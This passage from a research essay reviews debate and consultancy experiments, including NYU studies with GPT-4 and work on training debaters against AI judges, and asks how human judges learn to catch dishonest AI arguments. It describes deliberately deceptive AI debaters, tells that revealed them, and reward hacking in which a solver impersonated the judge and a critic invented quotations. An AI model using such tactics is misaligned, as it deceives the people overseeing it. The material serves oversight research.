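where Φ converts standard deviations back into a proportion. Putting in the sensitivity of 1.43 from human consultancy gives 84%, which is exactly the accuracy that judges achieved in human debate. On this reckoning, about two of the ten points by which debate beat consultancy came from canceling the judges' excess trust, and the other eight came from having a second argument to compare.

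The close match is partly luck. With so few consultancies, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 0.85 to 2.0, which would predict an accuracy between 73% and 92%. Debaters also answer each other, which the formula doesn't account for, and they had half as much space per turn as a consultant. Still, the calculation suggests that teaching debate judges to be more suspicious would help little, because the format already removes most of the harm from misplaced trust.

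### When suspicion leads to better evidence

Distrust can help a debate judge if it changes what she does before the verdict, such as making her ask for quotations or wait for a rebuttal when she would otherwise have stopped too early. An honest debater can usually meet such demands more easily than a dishonest one, so the judge sees evidence that separates the two sides, and her sensitivity increases.

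In the debate about Pashkov and the Cuban agents, the judge twice asked the dishonest debater for the full text of a conversation. The debater said it was too long to quote and gave fragments. The judge also asked the honest debater to show how Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and the debater quoted a line in which Pashkov plants their invoice in a stolen car. The judge then decided for the honest debater, noting that the dishonest one had not contested any of the other side's evidence.

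Judges who reviewed consultancies at NYU gave similar advice. One suggestion was to build a story supporting the opposite answer and confront the consultant with it. The consultant, honest or not, would then have to look for evidence against that story, which gave the judge more chances to expose a lie. Another was not to believe a debater just for engaging with the judge. The first suggestion produces new evidence, but a judge who followed only the second could come to distrust debaters in general.

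Human consultants relied more on evidence than debaters did, quoting an average of 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges give little weight to a consultant's unsupported claims because nobody is there to challenge them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

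A very distrustful judge would lose this advantage. She could insist on positive proof from both sides and infer nothing from an opponent's silence. That would protect her from confident falsehoods, but she could then settle only questions whose proof is short enough to quote, and debate is meant for harder ones. Michael and colleagues hope that judges can rely more on silence as debaters improve and as judges learn what debaters can refute. Feedback could help judges learn this, which would make them more willing to trust claims that an opponent leaves unchallenged.

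### The norm against obvious lies

In the original proposal, a judge automatically votes against any debater whom the opponent catches in a lie. Michael and colleagues did not ask their judges to do this, partly to see what norms would develop, but judges still typically turned strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie.

Judges who trust a debater less after an exposed falsehood can still trust the opponent, which makes this norm more useful in a debate than general distrust. It also gives both debaters a reason to check their claims.

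It can fail when honest debaters say false things or seem to. Michael and colleagues report that dishonest debaters sometimes persuaded the judge that a true statement was a lie, and that honest debaters sometimes misread the story, as in the debate about stolen emeralds in *Jupiter's Joke*. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

How heavily a judge should punish an exposed falsehood depends on how often each side commits one. Suppose opponents expose a false statement by the dishonest debater in 30% of debates and by the honest debater in 5%. An exposed debater is then dishonest about 86% of the time, so the judge should strongly favor the other side but remain well short of certain. If honest debaters improve and are exposed in only 1% of debates, the probability rises to about 97%. For this reason, Michael and colleagues expect the norm of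 punishing exposed falsehoods to become more useful as debaters get better.

Feedback could teach judges these probabilities, but slowly. At the rates in the example, a judge would see about three exposed falsehoods in eight debates. All three could easily come from dishonest debaters, and she might then conclude that the rule never fails.

Feedback may have strengthened the norm, since a judge who voted against a debater caught lying would usually learn that her vote was correct. But most people already think worse of someone they catch lying, and most of these judges came from competitive debating, where they were used to penalizing weak claims. Michael and colleagues do not report when the norm appeared or whether it grew stronger over the seven months.

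### What lie-detection training does

Lie detection researchers have studied suspicion and the ability to tell lies from truth for longer than debate researchers have. Their participants usually judge one speaker at a time, so the results apply more directly to consultancy than to debate.

*Accuracy of deception judgments*, a meta-analysis, found that untrained people generally regard those they interact with as honest. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, cite its figures that people correctly classify about 61% of true accounts and 48% of lies, which works out to a sensitivity of only about 0.23. The NYU judges did far better with human consultants, probably because they could ask questions and see verified quotations.

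Training sometimes replaces this trust with suspicion. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, used signal detection to examine how people judge suspects' denials. Neither training nor police experience affected people's ability to tell true denials from false ones, but both appeared to make them more likely to judge a suspect deceptive. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an earlier experiment with the same interviews, in which students trained in the Reid technique, a police interrogation method, were less accurate and more confident than untrained students.

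The direction of the shift can depend on what the trainer emphasizes. In *Training to detect what?*, Masip, Alonso and colleagues (2009) told one group that they were learning to detect deception and another that they were learning to detect truthfulness. The first group then called more statements deceptive, the second called fewer deceptive, and an untrained group did not change. Confidence rose in both trained groups. A debate judge who reviews only sessions in which a liar fooled her might become biased in the same way as the first group, so it would help her to also review honest arguments she wrongly rejected.

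The meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues is more favorable to training, which improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations across 30 studies. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy improved by 0.42 standard deviations on lies and by a nonsignificant 0.06 on truths. If people had only become more suspicious, their accuracy on truths should have fallen. Most likely, training made people somewhat better at telling lies from truths but also more suspicious, so nearly all of the benefit appeared on lies.

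Feedback improved accuracy by an average of 0.19 standard deviations in four studies that told people only whether their judgments were right. Without one unusually positive study, the improvement fell to 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero. Training in what to look for in the content of a statement improved accuracy more, by 0.65 standard deviations. Hauch and colleagues do not break down the feedback result by lies and truths, so it cannot show whether right-or-wrong feedback makes people more suspicious.

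### Misinformation games, with and without feedback

Research on fake news has had the same measurement problem. In *Bad News*, an online game that takes about 15 minutes, players pretend to spread misinformation and learn six manipulative techniques. Early studies found that players rated false news items as less reliable after the game, but some of those studies did not report ratings of true items. An experimenter who recorded only how often judges caught dishonest consultants would make the same mistake.

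Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. They measured discrimination as the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, and bias on a scale from −1 (calling everything true) to 1 (calling everything false). In one study, discrimination among 96 players did not change significantly (0.73 to 0.75), but bias rose significantly (0.07 to 0.24). Most of the other studies with comparable true and false items showed the same pattern. The games had mainly made people more skeptical of all news. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports similar results from a separate experiment.

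People do not always become more skeptical, though. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested 150 Indian nationals and found no significant change in discrimination or bias. An earlier study of Indian participants had found a clear gain in discrimination, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterward, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues switched the order for half of their participants. Debate researchers who compare early and late verdicts on different questions would need a similar precaution.

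The studies closest to correctness feedback added exercises to games about misinformation, in which players learned whether they had classified news items correctly. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and Maertens, 2024) reports that these exercises helped people tell real news from false news better than the game alone did, mainly because they got better at recognizing real news. General distrust would have made them worse at recognizing it.

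A summary of that work by Seabrooke and colleagues suggests that feedback can even limit distrust. In an experiment with 2,558 people, those who only played *Bad News* shifted toward skepticism by 0.35 standard deviations, while those who also did the feedback exercises shifted by 0.16. In a later experiment, players who received feedback became slightly more trusting. Discrimination improved by 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, which Seabrooke and colleagues consider negligible. The review *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about how well the games work.

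Feedback might restrain suspicion because, on a balanced set of items, it shows people the truths they wrongly rejected as well as the lies they accepted, while lessons about manipulation draw attention to lies. The NYU judges received balanced feedback, and their score penalized both errors equally. This suggests that the feedback should have moved them toward neutral trust, if they had seen enough consultancies to notice whether they were trusting too much or too little.

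But neutral trust is right only where lies are as common as truths. Seabrooke and colleagues object to general skepticism partly because most of the news that people see is true, and the same objection could apply to AI supervision. Suppose a consultant is honest 90% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 1.43, as with the human consultants at NYU. A judge whom feedback has taught to be perfectly neutral would be right 76% of the time. The most accurate criterion is

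c = ln(0.1 / 0.9) / 1.43 ≈ −1.54

which would make her right about 91% of the time, barely better than believing every consultant. She would also believe about 79% of the lies. If believing a lie does far more damage than rejecting a truth, the supervisor may reasonably want a more suspicious judge than the one who is right most often.

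## Whether judges learned the habits of particular debaters

Judges at NYU thought they had found ways to catch GPT-4 defending a wrong answer. They shared these in the group reviews, and Michael and colleagues published a list of the resulting tips. Some tips describe tells, surface habits that give away a particular debater or model when it argues for the wrong answer.

The list is the most direct evidence that judges in a debate experiment learned the habits of particular debaters. But it records only what participants believed had worked, and nobody measured whether judges who followed a tip were right more often. It is also unclear how much correctness feedback helped judges learn these habits. They usually had to know the correct answer to connect a habit with dishonesty, but GPT-4 sometimes made the answer so obvious that they may not have needed the feedback.

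### General methods and tells of GPT-4

Some of the tips, such as asking for the text around a quotation, should work on almost any debater. A dishonest debater who quotes a misleading line cannot change the lines before and after it.

One example is a human consultancy about *Muck Man*, a story in which people have their bodies altered to live on other planets. The consultant argued that the main benefit of the alteration was superhuman powers, and quoted part of a sentence about the advantages of altered bodies. The judge asked for more of the passage. Five messages later, after several more requests, the consultant quoted a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by working in an altered body, which supported the other answer. The judge eventually chose correctly, which Michael and colleagues call unusual for a consultancy.

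Other tips relied on how GPT-4 behaved. Judges reported that asking it about the other answer often revealed when it was arguing for the wrong one, and that asking for a summary of the whole story might have the same effect. They also became suspicious when it used few quotations, or ones that had little to do with its argument.

Advice about human consultants in the same list suggests that these signs of dishonesty were specific to GPT-4. Participants warned that asking a human consultant for evidence for the other side might not work, and they advised dishonest consultants to reply that the story contained no such evidence.

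| Tip | Why it might work | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the text around a quotation | The debater can't alter the story | A debater who avoids the request without looking suspicious |
| Put the rival story to the consultant | The consultant has to look for evidence against it | A consultant who can find misleading evidence that sounds convincing |
| Ask GPT-4 for a summary | It may summarize accurately even when this hurts its case | A debater that slants its summaries |
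| Ask GPT-4 about the other answer | It often answers helpfully | A debater that denies there is any evidence |
| Look for few or unrelated quotations | GPT-4 is bad at making the text fit a wrong answer | A debater that is better at finding ambiguous lines |

The last column is an assessment, since nobody tested the tips on a debater that had changed in these ways.

In two sessions about Pashkov and the Cuban agents, a person and GPT-4 responded differently when asked to summarize the story. The human consultant defending the wrong answer left out the scene in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. That scene was strong evidence for the correct answer. In a debate between two copies of GPT-4, the copy defending the wrong answer included the invoice in its summary.

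The second session is only weak evidence of a tell, because the honest copy had just quoted the same line. The judge did not treat it as decisive either. After several more rounds, the judge complained that the debate was going in circles and ended it with 65% credence in the correct answer.

### Why GPT-4 gave itself away

Michael and colleagues attribute the summary tell to GPT-4's training. A request for a summary resembles the ordinary tasks people give an AI assistant, so GPT-4 may have summarized accurately even when accuracy hurt its case.

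The researchers' instructions may have made this tell more obvious. They told GPT-4 never to concede its answer, but they also gave it example transcripts and asked it to notice how actively the debaters responded to the judge's requests. A dishonest consultant that responded too readily to its judge's requests could end up conceding. Telling GPT-4 to slant every summary toward its answer might have removed much of the tell without new training.

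The quotation tell probably had a different cause. A story usually contains less support for a wrong answer than for the right one, so a dishonest debater has to find an ambiguous line and interpret it misleadingly. Judges thought GPT-4 was bad at this. A model that searched the story more carefully would do better, and one that kept only its most persuasive draft, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did, might too.

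Even for GPT-4, quoting little may not have been a reliable sign of dishonesty. As a consultant, it quoted an average of only 169 characters of new text per round, well under half the human average, but Michael and colleagues do not give separate figures for honest and dishonest consultants. If GPT-4 quoted just as little when it was honest, the tip would have led judges to reject correct answers.

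Even a good tell is more useful when it appears than when it doesn't. Suppose half of consultancies are dishonest, and GPT-4 shows a tell in 60% of those and 10% of honest ones. A judge who sees the tell should be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86% sure that the consultant is dishonest. A judge who doesn't see it should be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69% sure that the consultant is honest. This fits the finding that judges were right more often with dishonest GPT-4 consultants than with honest ones.

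Suppose a new version of the model shows the habit in 10% of consultancies, whether or not it is honest. Neither the habit nor its absence is then evidence of honesty or dishonesty. A judge who still relies on it will be 69% confident in consultants who are honest only half the time. Without feedback, she might not notice the change.

The tips for judging GPT-4 describe signs of dishonesty but no signs of honesty. According to Hauch and colleagues, when lie-detection training taught people signs of truth instead of signs of deception, only their accuracy on true statements improved. The NYU judges misjudged honest GPT-4 consultants more often than dishonest ones, so they might have gained more from studying how GPT-4 argued when it was right.

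### Why judges differed so much with AI consultants

Michael and colleagues' statistical model includes a general skill level for each judge and an adjustment to it for each kind of session except human debate, which was the baseline. The estimated variance of this adjustment was 2.8 in AI consultancy, 0.6 in AI debate and 0.3 in human consultancy, on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict).

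Judges one standard deviation below and above the average would be right about 60% and 86% of the time in human consultancy, compared with 52% and 97% in AI consultancy. The much wider range with GPT-4 consultants is what one would expect if some judges had learned GPT-4's tells and others had not.

But judges differed much less in AI debates, which used the same model, and this suggests that tells weren't the main reason for the wide differences elsewhere. The evidence isn't decisive, because a debate already includes a second copy of GPT-4 arguing for the other answer. Asking one copy about the other side adds little there, so the tell would be less useful.

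Two of the researchers who served as judges had developed the AI debater, so they probably knew its habits before they received any feedback on it. Other participants may have used ChatGPT a lot, and people who often write with language models can be very good at recognizing AI-written text without any training.

A judge's patience could matter too, because a judge who kept asking questions had more chances to catch GPT-4 in a mistake, even if she knew nothing about its habits. AI consultancies varied more in length than any other kind of session, with a standard deviation of 3.8 rounds.

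Some of the apparent variation could be luck. Participants judged about four AI consultancies each on average. If 19 equally skilled judges each had an 80% chance of being right in each of four consultancies, about eight would get all four right, and three or four would get two or fewer right. The model is meant to separate luck from skill, but there is very little data on each judge, and Michael and colleagues give no margin of error for the variances.

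### Recognizing colleagues

Human debaters also have habits, and at NYU a group of 19 people judged one another's debates for months. A judge who recognized a colleague might remember that this person became vague when defending a wrong answer. Her accuracy would then depend partly on knowing her colleagues and would overstate how well she could judge debates between strangers.

The researchers hid participants' names until after the survey, but judges had other ways to guess who was writing. Usually only two or three participants had read a given story, and many people worked during the same scheduled hours. Some also had distinctive writing styles. In the human debate and the human consultancy about Pashkov, the defenses of the wrong answer begin almost identically and share the misspelling "colonol", so the same person probably wrote both.

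A judge who recognized a debater could not tell from that alone which answer the researchers had assigned. She also had to know how that person argued when honest and when dishonest, and she had few chances to learn this. The 154 human debates had two debaters each and the 96 human consultancies had one consultant each, so judges faced a human debater or consultant 404 times. There are 19 × 18 = 342 ways to pair a judge with another participant, so on average a judge met each colleague slightly more than once.

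Participation was uneven, so some pairs must have met more often than others. If ten people had done all the work, each judge would have met each colleague about 4.5 times, which is still very few meetings for learning how someone lies. Judges could also learn this from group reviews, and members of the debate team may already have known one another's styles.

Participants' survey guesses could help researchers measure how often judges recognized one another, but Michael and colleagues do not report how many guesses were right. Even a correct guess would not prove that recognition had affected the verdict. Judges filled in the survey after learning the correct answer, so a judge might have realized only then that the losing argument sounded like a particular colleague. Asking for the guess before the verdict would be better, although it might encourage judges to think about identity.

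### A test of what carries over

Experimenters could separate general skill from knowledge of a particular debater's tells by changing the debater after training. They would randomly split judges into two groups and have both judge the same debates by an AI debater, A. Only one group would learn the correct answers. Both groups would then judge debates on new questions, without feedback, by three debaters: A, an unfamiliar debater B, and a version of A trained further to win.

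Debater B should come from a different developer, because related models may share habits. The group without feedback is needed because some debaters are harder to judge than others. The invented results below show judges' accuracy in the final test under three assumptions about what they learned from feedback.

| Group | Debater A | Debater B | Retrained A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 70% | 72% | 62% |
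| Feedback taught general skill | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| Feedback taught only A's tells | 80% | 72% | 57% |
| Feedback taught a mixture | 80% | 76% | 63% |

An experiment that tested judges only on A would find 80% accuracy in all three cases. The results would differ with the other debaters. If feedback taught general skill, judges who received it would do ten points better than judges without feedback, whoever was debating. If it taught only tells, they would have no advantage with B, and they would do worse than judges without feedback on the retrained A, because they would trust it whenever the old tells were missing.

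In the mixed case, judges keep a four-point advantage with B. Those four points reflect general skill, and the other six points they gain with A come from knowing A's habits. With the retrained A, the advantage shrinks to one point because relying on A's old habits loses them three of the four points from general skill. This calculation assumes that general skill helps equally with every debater, which may not be true.

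Measuring such a mixture would take a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the advantage is larger with A (ten points) than with B (four points), the number of verdicts needed from each group on each debater is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.72 × 0.28) / (0.10 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,640

That makes about 6,600 verdicts before anyone tests the retrained debater. If feedback taught judges only the debaters' tells, the difference would be ten points instead of six, and about 600 verdicts from each group on each debater would be enough.

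Khan and colleagues did something similar to one part of this test when they switched to weaker debaters. After weeks of judging GPT-4 models, their judges became less accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. This may be because the judges no longer knew the debaters' habits, but the weaker debaters also argued worse. A group of judges who were new to all the models could have helped separate these explanations.

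### Learning from one kind of lie

*Producing deception detection expertise* (Blair, Levine and Vasquez, 2015) reports a lie-detection experiment that is close to a transfer test. Over eight weeks, 19 students watched six sets of videos. In the first five sets, people said whether they had cheated on an exam. After judging each video, the students learned whether the person had told the truth, and their accuracy rose from about 69% to about 89%.

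In the sixth set, people said whether they had committed a mock robbery, and accuracy fell from 89% to 46%, about the level of guessing. The students had apparently learned to recognize lies about cheating, which did not help them with lies about a robbery. The new videos may also have been harder, and there were too few students for a precise estimate. Still, such a large fall is a strong reason not to treat success on familiar material as general skill.

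Feedback can teach people to spot only the clues that the material contains. In *Learning to detect deception from three communication channels*, Zuckerman, Koestner and Colella (1985) asked people to judge whether recorded messages were truthful from speech, the speaker's face or both. People who were told the answer after each judgment did better overall than those who were not. Their advantage grew during the test when they could hear the speech, but not when they saw only the face. The researchers concluded that faces offered few clues to learn. Debate judges read text that may contain many clues, but a debater with no consistent habits would give them little to learn.

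### Learning to recognize AI-made images and text

Recent research on AI-generated faces compares general training with training on a single model. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) first catalogs visible flaws in faces from five image generators. More than half of the GPT-5 faces looked too perfect, but the researchers found none of the mismatched earrings common in faces from three older generators.

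They then trained 524 people with short videos and practice questions that explained the correct answers. Some participants learned about flaws in all five generators, and others only about the one whose images they would be tested on. The table shows how often participants correctly classified a single image as real or fake before and after training.

| Generator | Training on all five generators | Training on this generator only |
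|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% to 72.0% | 65.1% to 79.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% to 81.2% | 89.4% to 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% to 75.7% | 82.0% to 93.9% |

Training on a single generator took less time than general training but worked better in all three cases. General training made people less accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, perhaps because many of the flaws they had learned to look for did not apply to it. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly.

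People can therefore learn a model's tells quickly and remember them for months, at least when someone points them out. The researchers tested each participant on fakes from only one generator, so the results do not show how someone trained only on GPT-5 would do with another model. The experiment suggests that judges who face the same AI debater throughout a study could become much more accurate by learning its habits, without becoming better judges of arguments.

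Natural ability does not replace this kind of knowledge. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports that people with exceptional face-recognition ability performed at about chance level without training. Training that pointed out flaws and gave feedback after each image helped them about as much as it helped other people. If GPT-4's tells worked the same way, sharing them in a group review could have helped both strong and weak judges.

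Learning to spot fakes can also make people doubt real examples. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short training session raised accuracy by 3.69 percentage points, but participants became worse at identifying real faces. The NYU judges had a similar problem with honest GPT-4 consultants, although nobody has shown that the tips caused their difficulty.

Tells in text may be harder to learn. *TURING* (2026) tested how well people identify AI-written text and found a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%, which is negligible in practice. Annotators tended to label text as AI-written when it seemed monotonous or poorly connected, but the descriptions they chose to justify their labels had very little effect on accuracy. Debate judges have an advantage because they can ask questions, and the summary tell appears only when a judge asks for a summary.

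### When an update breaks what people have learned

An AI system can improve while the people who use it do worse. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game in which an AI assistant labeled objects as defective or not. The true labels were random, so workers could not learn the task, but they could learn when the assistant made mistakes, which might be on every blue square, for instance.

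Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct label computed, which earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its label would earn nothing on average. A worker who knew exactly when it was wrong could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object (0.80 × 4).

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers updated the assistant to be right 85% of the time. When the update only removed errors, workers did better. When it also introduced errors in new places, they did worse than they would have with the old assistant, because they had to learn its mistakes again.

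A simple calculation shows how large the loss can be. Suppose all of the new errors fall on objects that the worker has learned to trust. She still rejects the assistant's label on the 20% of objects where it used to be wrong and accepts it on the other 80%. Of all the objects, she now accepts correct labels on 65% and wrong labels on 15%, so she earns

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

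Her earnings fall by 94% although the assistant has become more accurate.

Workers in this game received feedback after every decision, so they could discover the new errors and recover. A debate judge who is no longer told the correct answers would be much less likely to notice that a debater's habits had changed. The assistant also was not rewarded for making errors where workers trusted it, whereas training a debater to win rewards it for dropping the habits that judges have learned to spot.

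## How far human learning can keep up with stronger AI debaters

Human judges learn far more slowly than AI debaters. This may not matter much in debate, because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent, who can explain the debater's tricks to the judge. But it matters a great deal if debaters learn to exploit the judge's mistakes in ways that no opponent can correct. Recent experiments offer evidence for both possibilities, but none gave human judges correctness feedback while the debaters improved.

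### How fast each side learns

The NYU team took seven months to collect 413 sessions. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments, which took more than a thousand hours. The average judgment therefore took at least nine minutes and, at $35 an hour, cost at least $5.40. A judge could see each story only once, so every further debate for that judge needed another story, with a question and a reliable answer.

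AI judges work much faster than people. Carro and colleagues analyzed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI judges in a single study, without training any debaters. At the pace of Khan and colleagues' judges, people would have needed at least 11,500 hours to match the AI judges' 75,000 decisions, which would have cost at least $400,000.

Debaters also change while judges are still getting used to them. Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4-Turbo six days after their first experiment began. In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested debates with Claude Opus 4.6. By October, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to write its training code and launch its runs. If a debater stays in use for five months, a judge working at the NYU pace gets about 16 sessions with it, across different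 formats.

What a debater learns about a judge may also apply to more questions than what the judge learns about debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it for convincing an AI judge, and another by rewarding it for matching the correct answers. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the model that learned to convince the judge lost less of its reward on new problems than the other model did. They suggest that an AI judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. But much of what human judges learn from one story doesn't help them with the next.

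A group of judges can at least notice trouble sooner than its members can learn from it. Suppose a new trick doubles the judges' error rate in debates from 12% to 24%. By the formula used earlier, the number of debates needed from before and after the change is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.24) / (0.88 − 0.76)² ≈ 157

Khan and colleagues' 21 judges completed about 120 debates a week in the main test, so the group would complete 157 debates in about nine days, while a single judge would take about six months. But the researchers would need the correct answers to detect the change, and they would still have to work out what the trick was.

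### Why judges may not have to keep up

Judges don't have to understand every new tactic if the opposing debater does. Khan and colleagues tested this idea with AI judges. Their Elo tournament included 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. Each debater got an overall rating, a rating for arguing correct answers and a rating for arguing incorrect ones. The Elo formula given earlier converts the gap between the last two ratings into the judge's accuracy in a debate between two copies of the same debater. A gap of 200 points gives 76% accuracy, which the AI judges achieved with the most persuasive debaters. The human judges' 88% corresponds to a gap of about 346 points. If training raises both ratings by 300 points, the gap stays the same, and so does the accuracy of a judge who has learned nothing. If the rating for incorrect answers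 rises by 100 points more than the rating for correct ones, accuracy falls from 88% to 80%.

In the tournament, the gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had copies of each model debate each other on 400 other questions, and the AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But in consultancy, selecting more persuasive drafts helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, and accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. If a consultant could persuade the judge of any answer, the judge would be right half the time.

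The evidence that debate works better when debaters are more persuasive comes from AI judges, which aren't always persuaded by the same arguments as people. The debaters were also only mildly optimized, by choosing the best of 16 drafts. This method selects from what the model already tends to write, whereas training can teach it tactics it has never used.

Elasky and colleagues cite research by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared several ways of supervising a stronger system. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in strength between the supervisor and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

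### Training debaters against a judge that never learns

Kenton and colleagues kept their judge fixed throughout training, so their experiment shows what an opponent can do for a judge that doesn't learn, at least when the judge is a model. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic. The solver answered a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and the critic argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

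Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. The solver learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the missing opponent. About 90% of its solutions included such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that learned directly from the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45% of the accuracy lost by training without correct answers. In early tests, critics that did not train alongside the solver produced results no better than having no critic. This supports the idea that the opponent has to keep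 learning even if the judge doesn't.

The team also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to write fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts became less reliable much faster than the stronger judge's. When the solver could reply to the critic, the solver's accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply, so the extra round of debate partly made up for the weaker judge. But the weaker judge's reliability still started lower and kept declining, at about the same rate as the stronger judge's had in debates without a reply.

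The debaters' behavior was also less encouraging than the accuracy figures. In front of the weak judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver answered in bold type and capitals. In early experiments without word limits, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a 150-word limit, so the judge didn't have to learn to resist long arguments, but the limit also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think that training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them in some way.

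In another test, the team used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether or not the solver was right. The critic improved only slowly. When the team instead rewarded it for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, so it could identify wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. If so, a judge who learned to respond to good objections could help considerably.

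Elasky and colleagues found something similar without training any models, when they compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the model defends its own answer. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But checking an objection before believing it is a general habit that people could plausibly learn from correctness feedback, though it will help only while the objections are simple enough to check.

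### What persuasive debaters can exploit

The experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which altered speeches swayed human judges, used four detective stories. In each debate, the innocent suspect was one many earlier readers had blamed. Each side gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The instructions allowed competing interpretations but no invented evidence.

For each story, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In each altered debate, one side used one of four techniques: building its case around facts from the opening speech, adding unnecessary detail, using logical fallacies or using technical jargon. The researchers made two versions for each combination of side and technique. They recruited 400 people, paid them $4.50 each with a $0.50 bonus for the right verdict, and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read too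 fast. After giving a verdict, judges rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and answered questions about bias.

The overall shift toward the altered side was statistically significant, but the separate estimates for the four techniques, from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, were not. Of the 297 people who judged altered debates, 86 rated their confidence at 6 or 7, and judges at these levels were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the altered side. Experience judging or taking part in debates did not make people more accurate, and familiarity with a technique did not help them resist it. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not.

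These results are a reason for caution about relying on experience, but they are weak evidence about feedback because each person judged only one debate. The published figures imply that judges were right in about 52% of all debates and 51% of the unaltered ones. Judges showed so little skill that their confidence and experience could hardly have tracked it. The margin of error for 86 people is about 11 points, so the most confident judges may have been no worse than the rest. Judges reported their own experience, and nobody knows how much of it included learning the correct answer.

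Two further results suggest that feedback might struggle to teach judges to spot an altered side, or to judge more accurately once they have. About 30% of the people who judged altered debates correctly identified the altered side. They chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%), but their verdicts were about as accurate (52% against 51%). The altered side accused the real culprit half the time, so discounting it led judges away from the truth about as often as toward it.

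In a story about a diamond necklace, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 85% of the time, while those who gave other reasons were right 25% of the time. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, and the others 76%. A judge given feedback on the first story might learn to trust physical evidence above all, and then do worse on the second.

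In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI system was usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. The model answered three of the four correctly. Participants were right 71% of the time, below the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. First reading arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

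In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about twenty minutes researching each of 48 questions after seeing GPT-4's answer. Their research made them more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also had a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but were no more accurate than the rest (73% compared with 74%).

Correctness feedback could make this deference worse, because a judge who always agrees with the system is marked correct whenever the system is right. She would have 25 mistakes per hundred cases to learn from if the system were right 75% of the time, but only one if it were right 99% of the time. The experiments discussed earlier avoided this problem by making half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer, but people who supervise a real system may know which answer it prefers.

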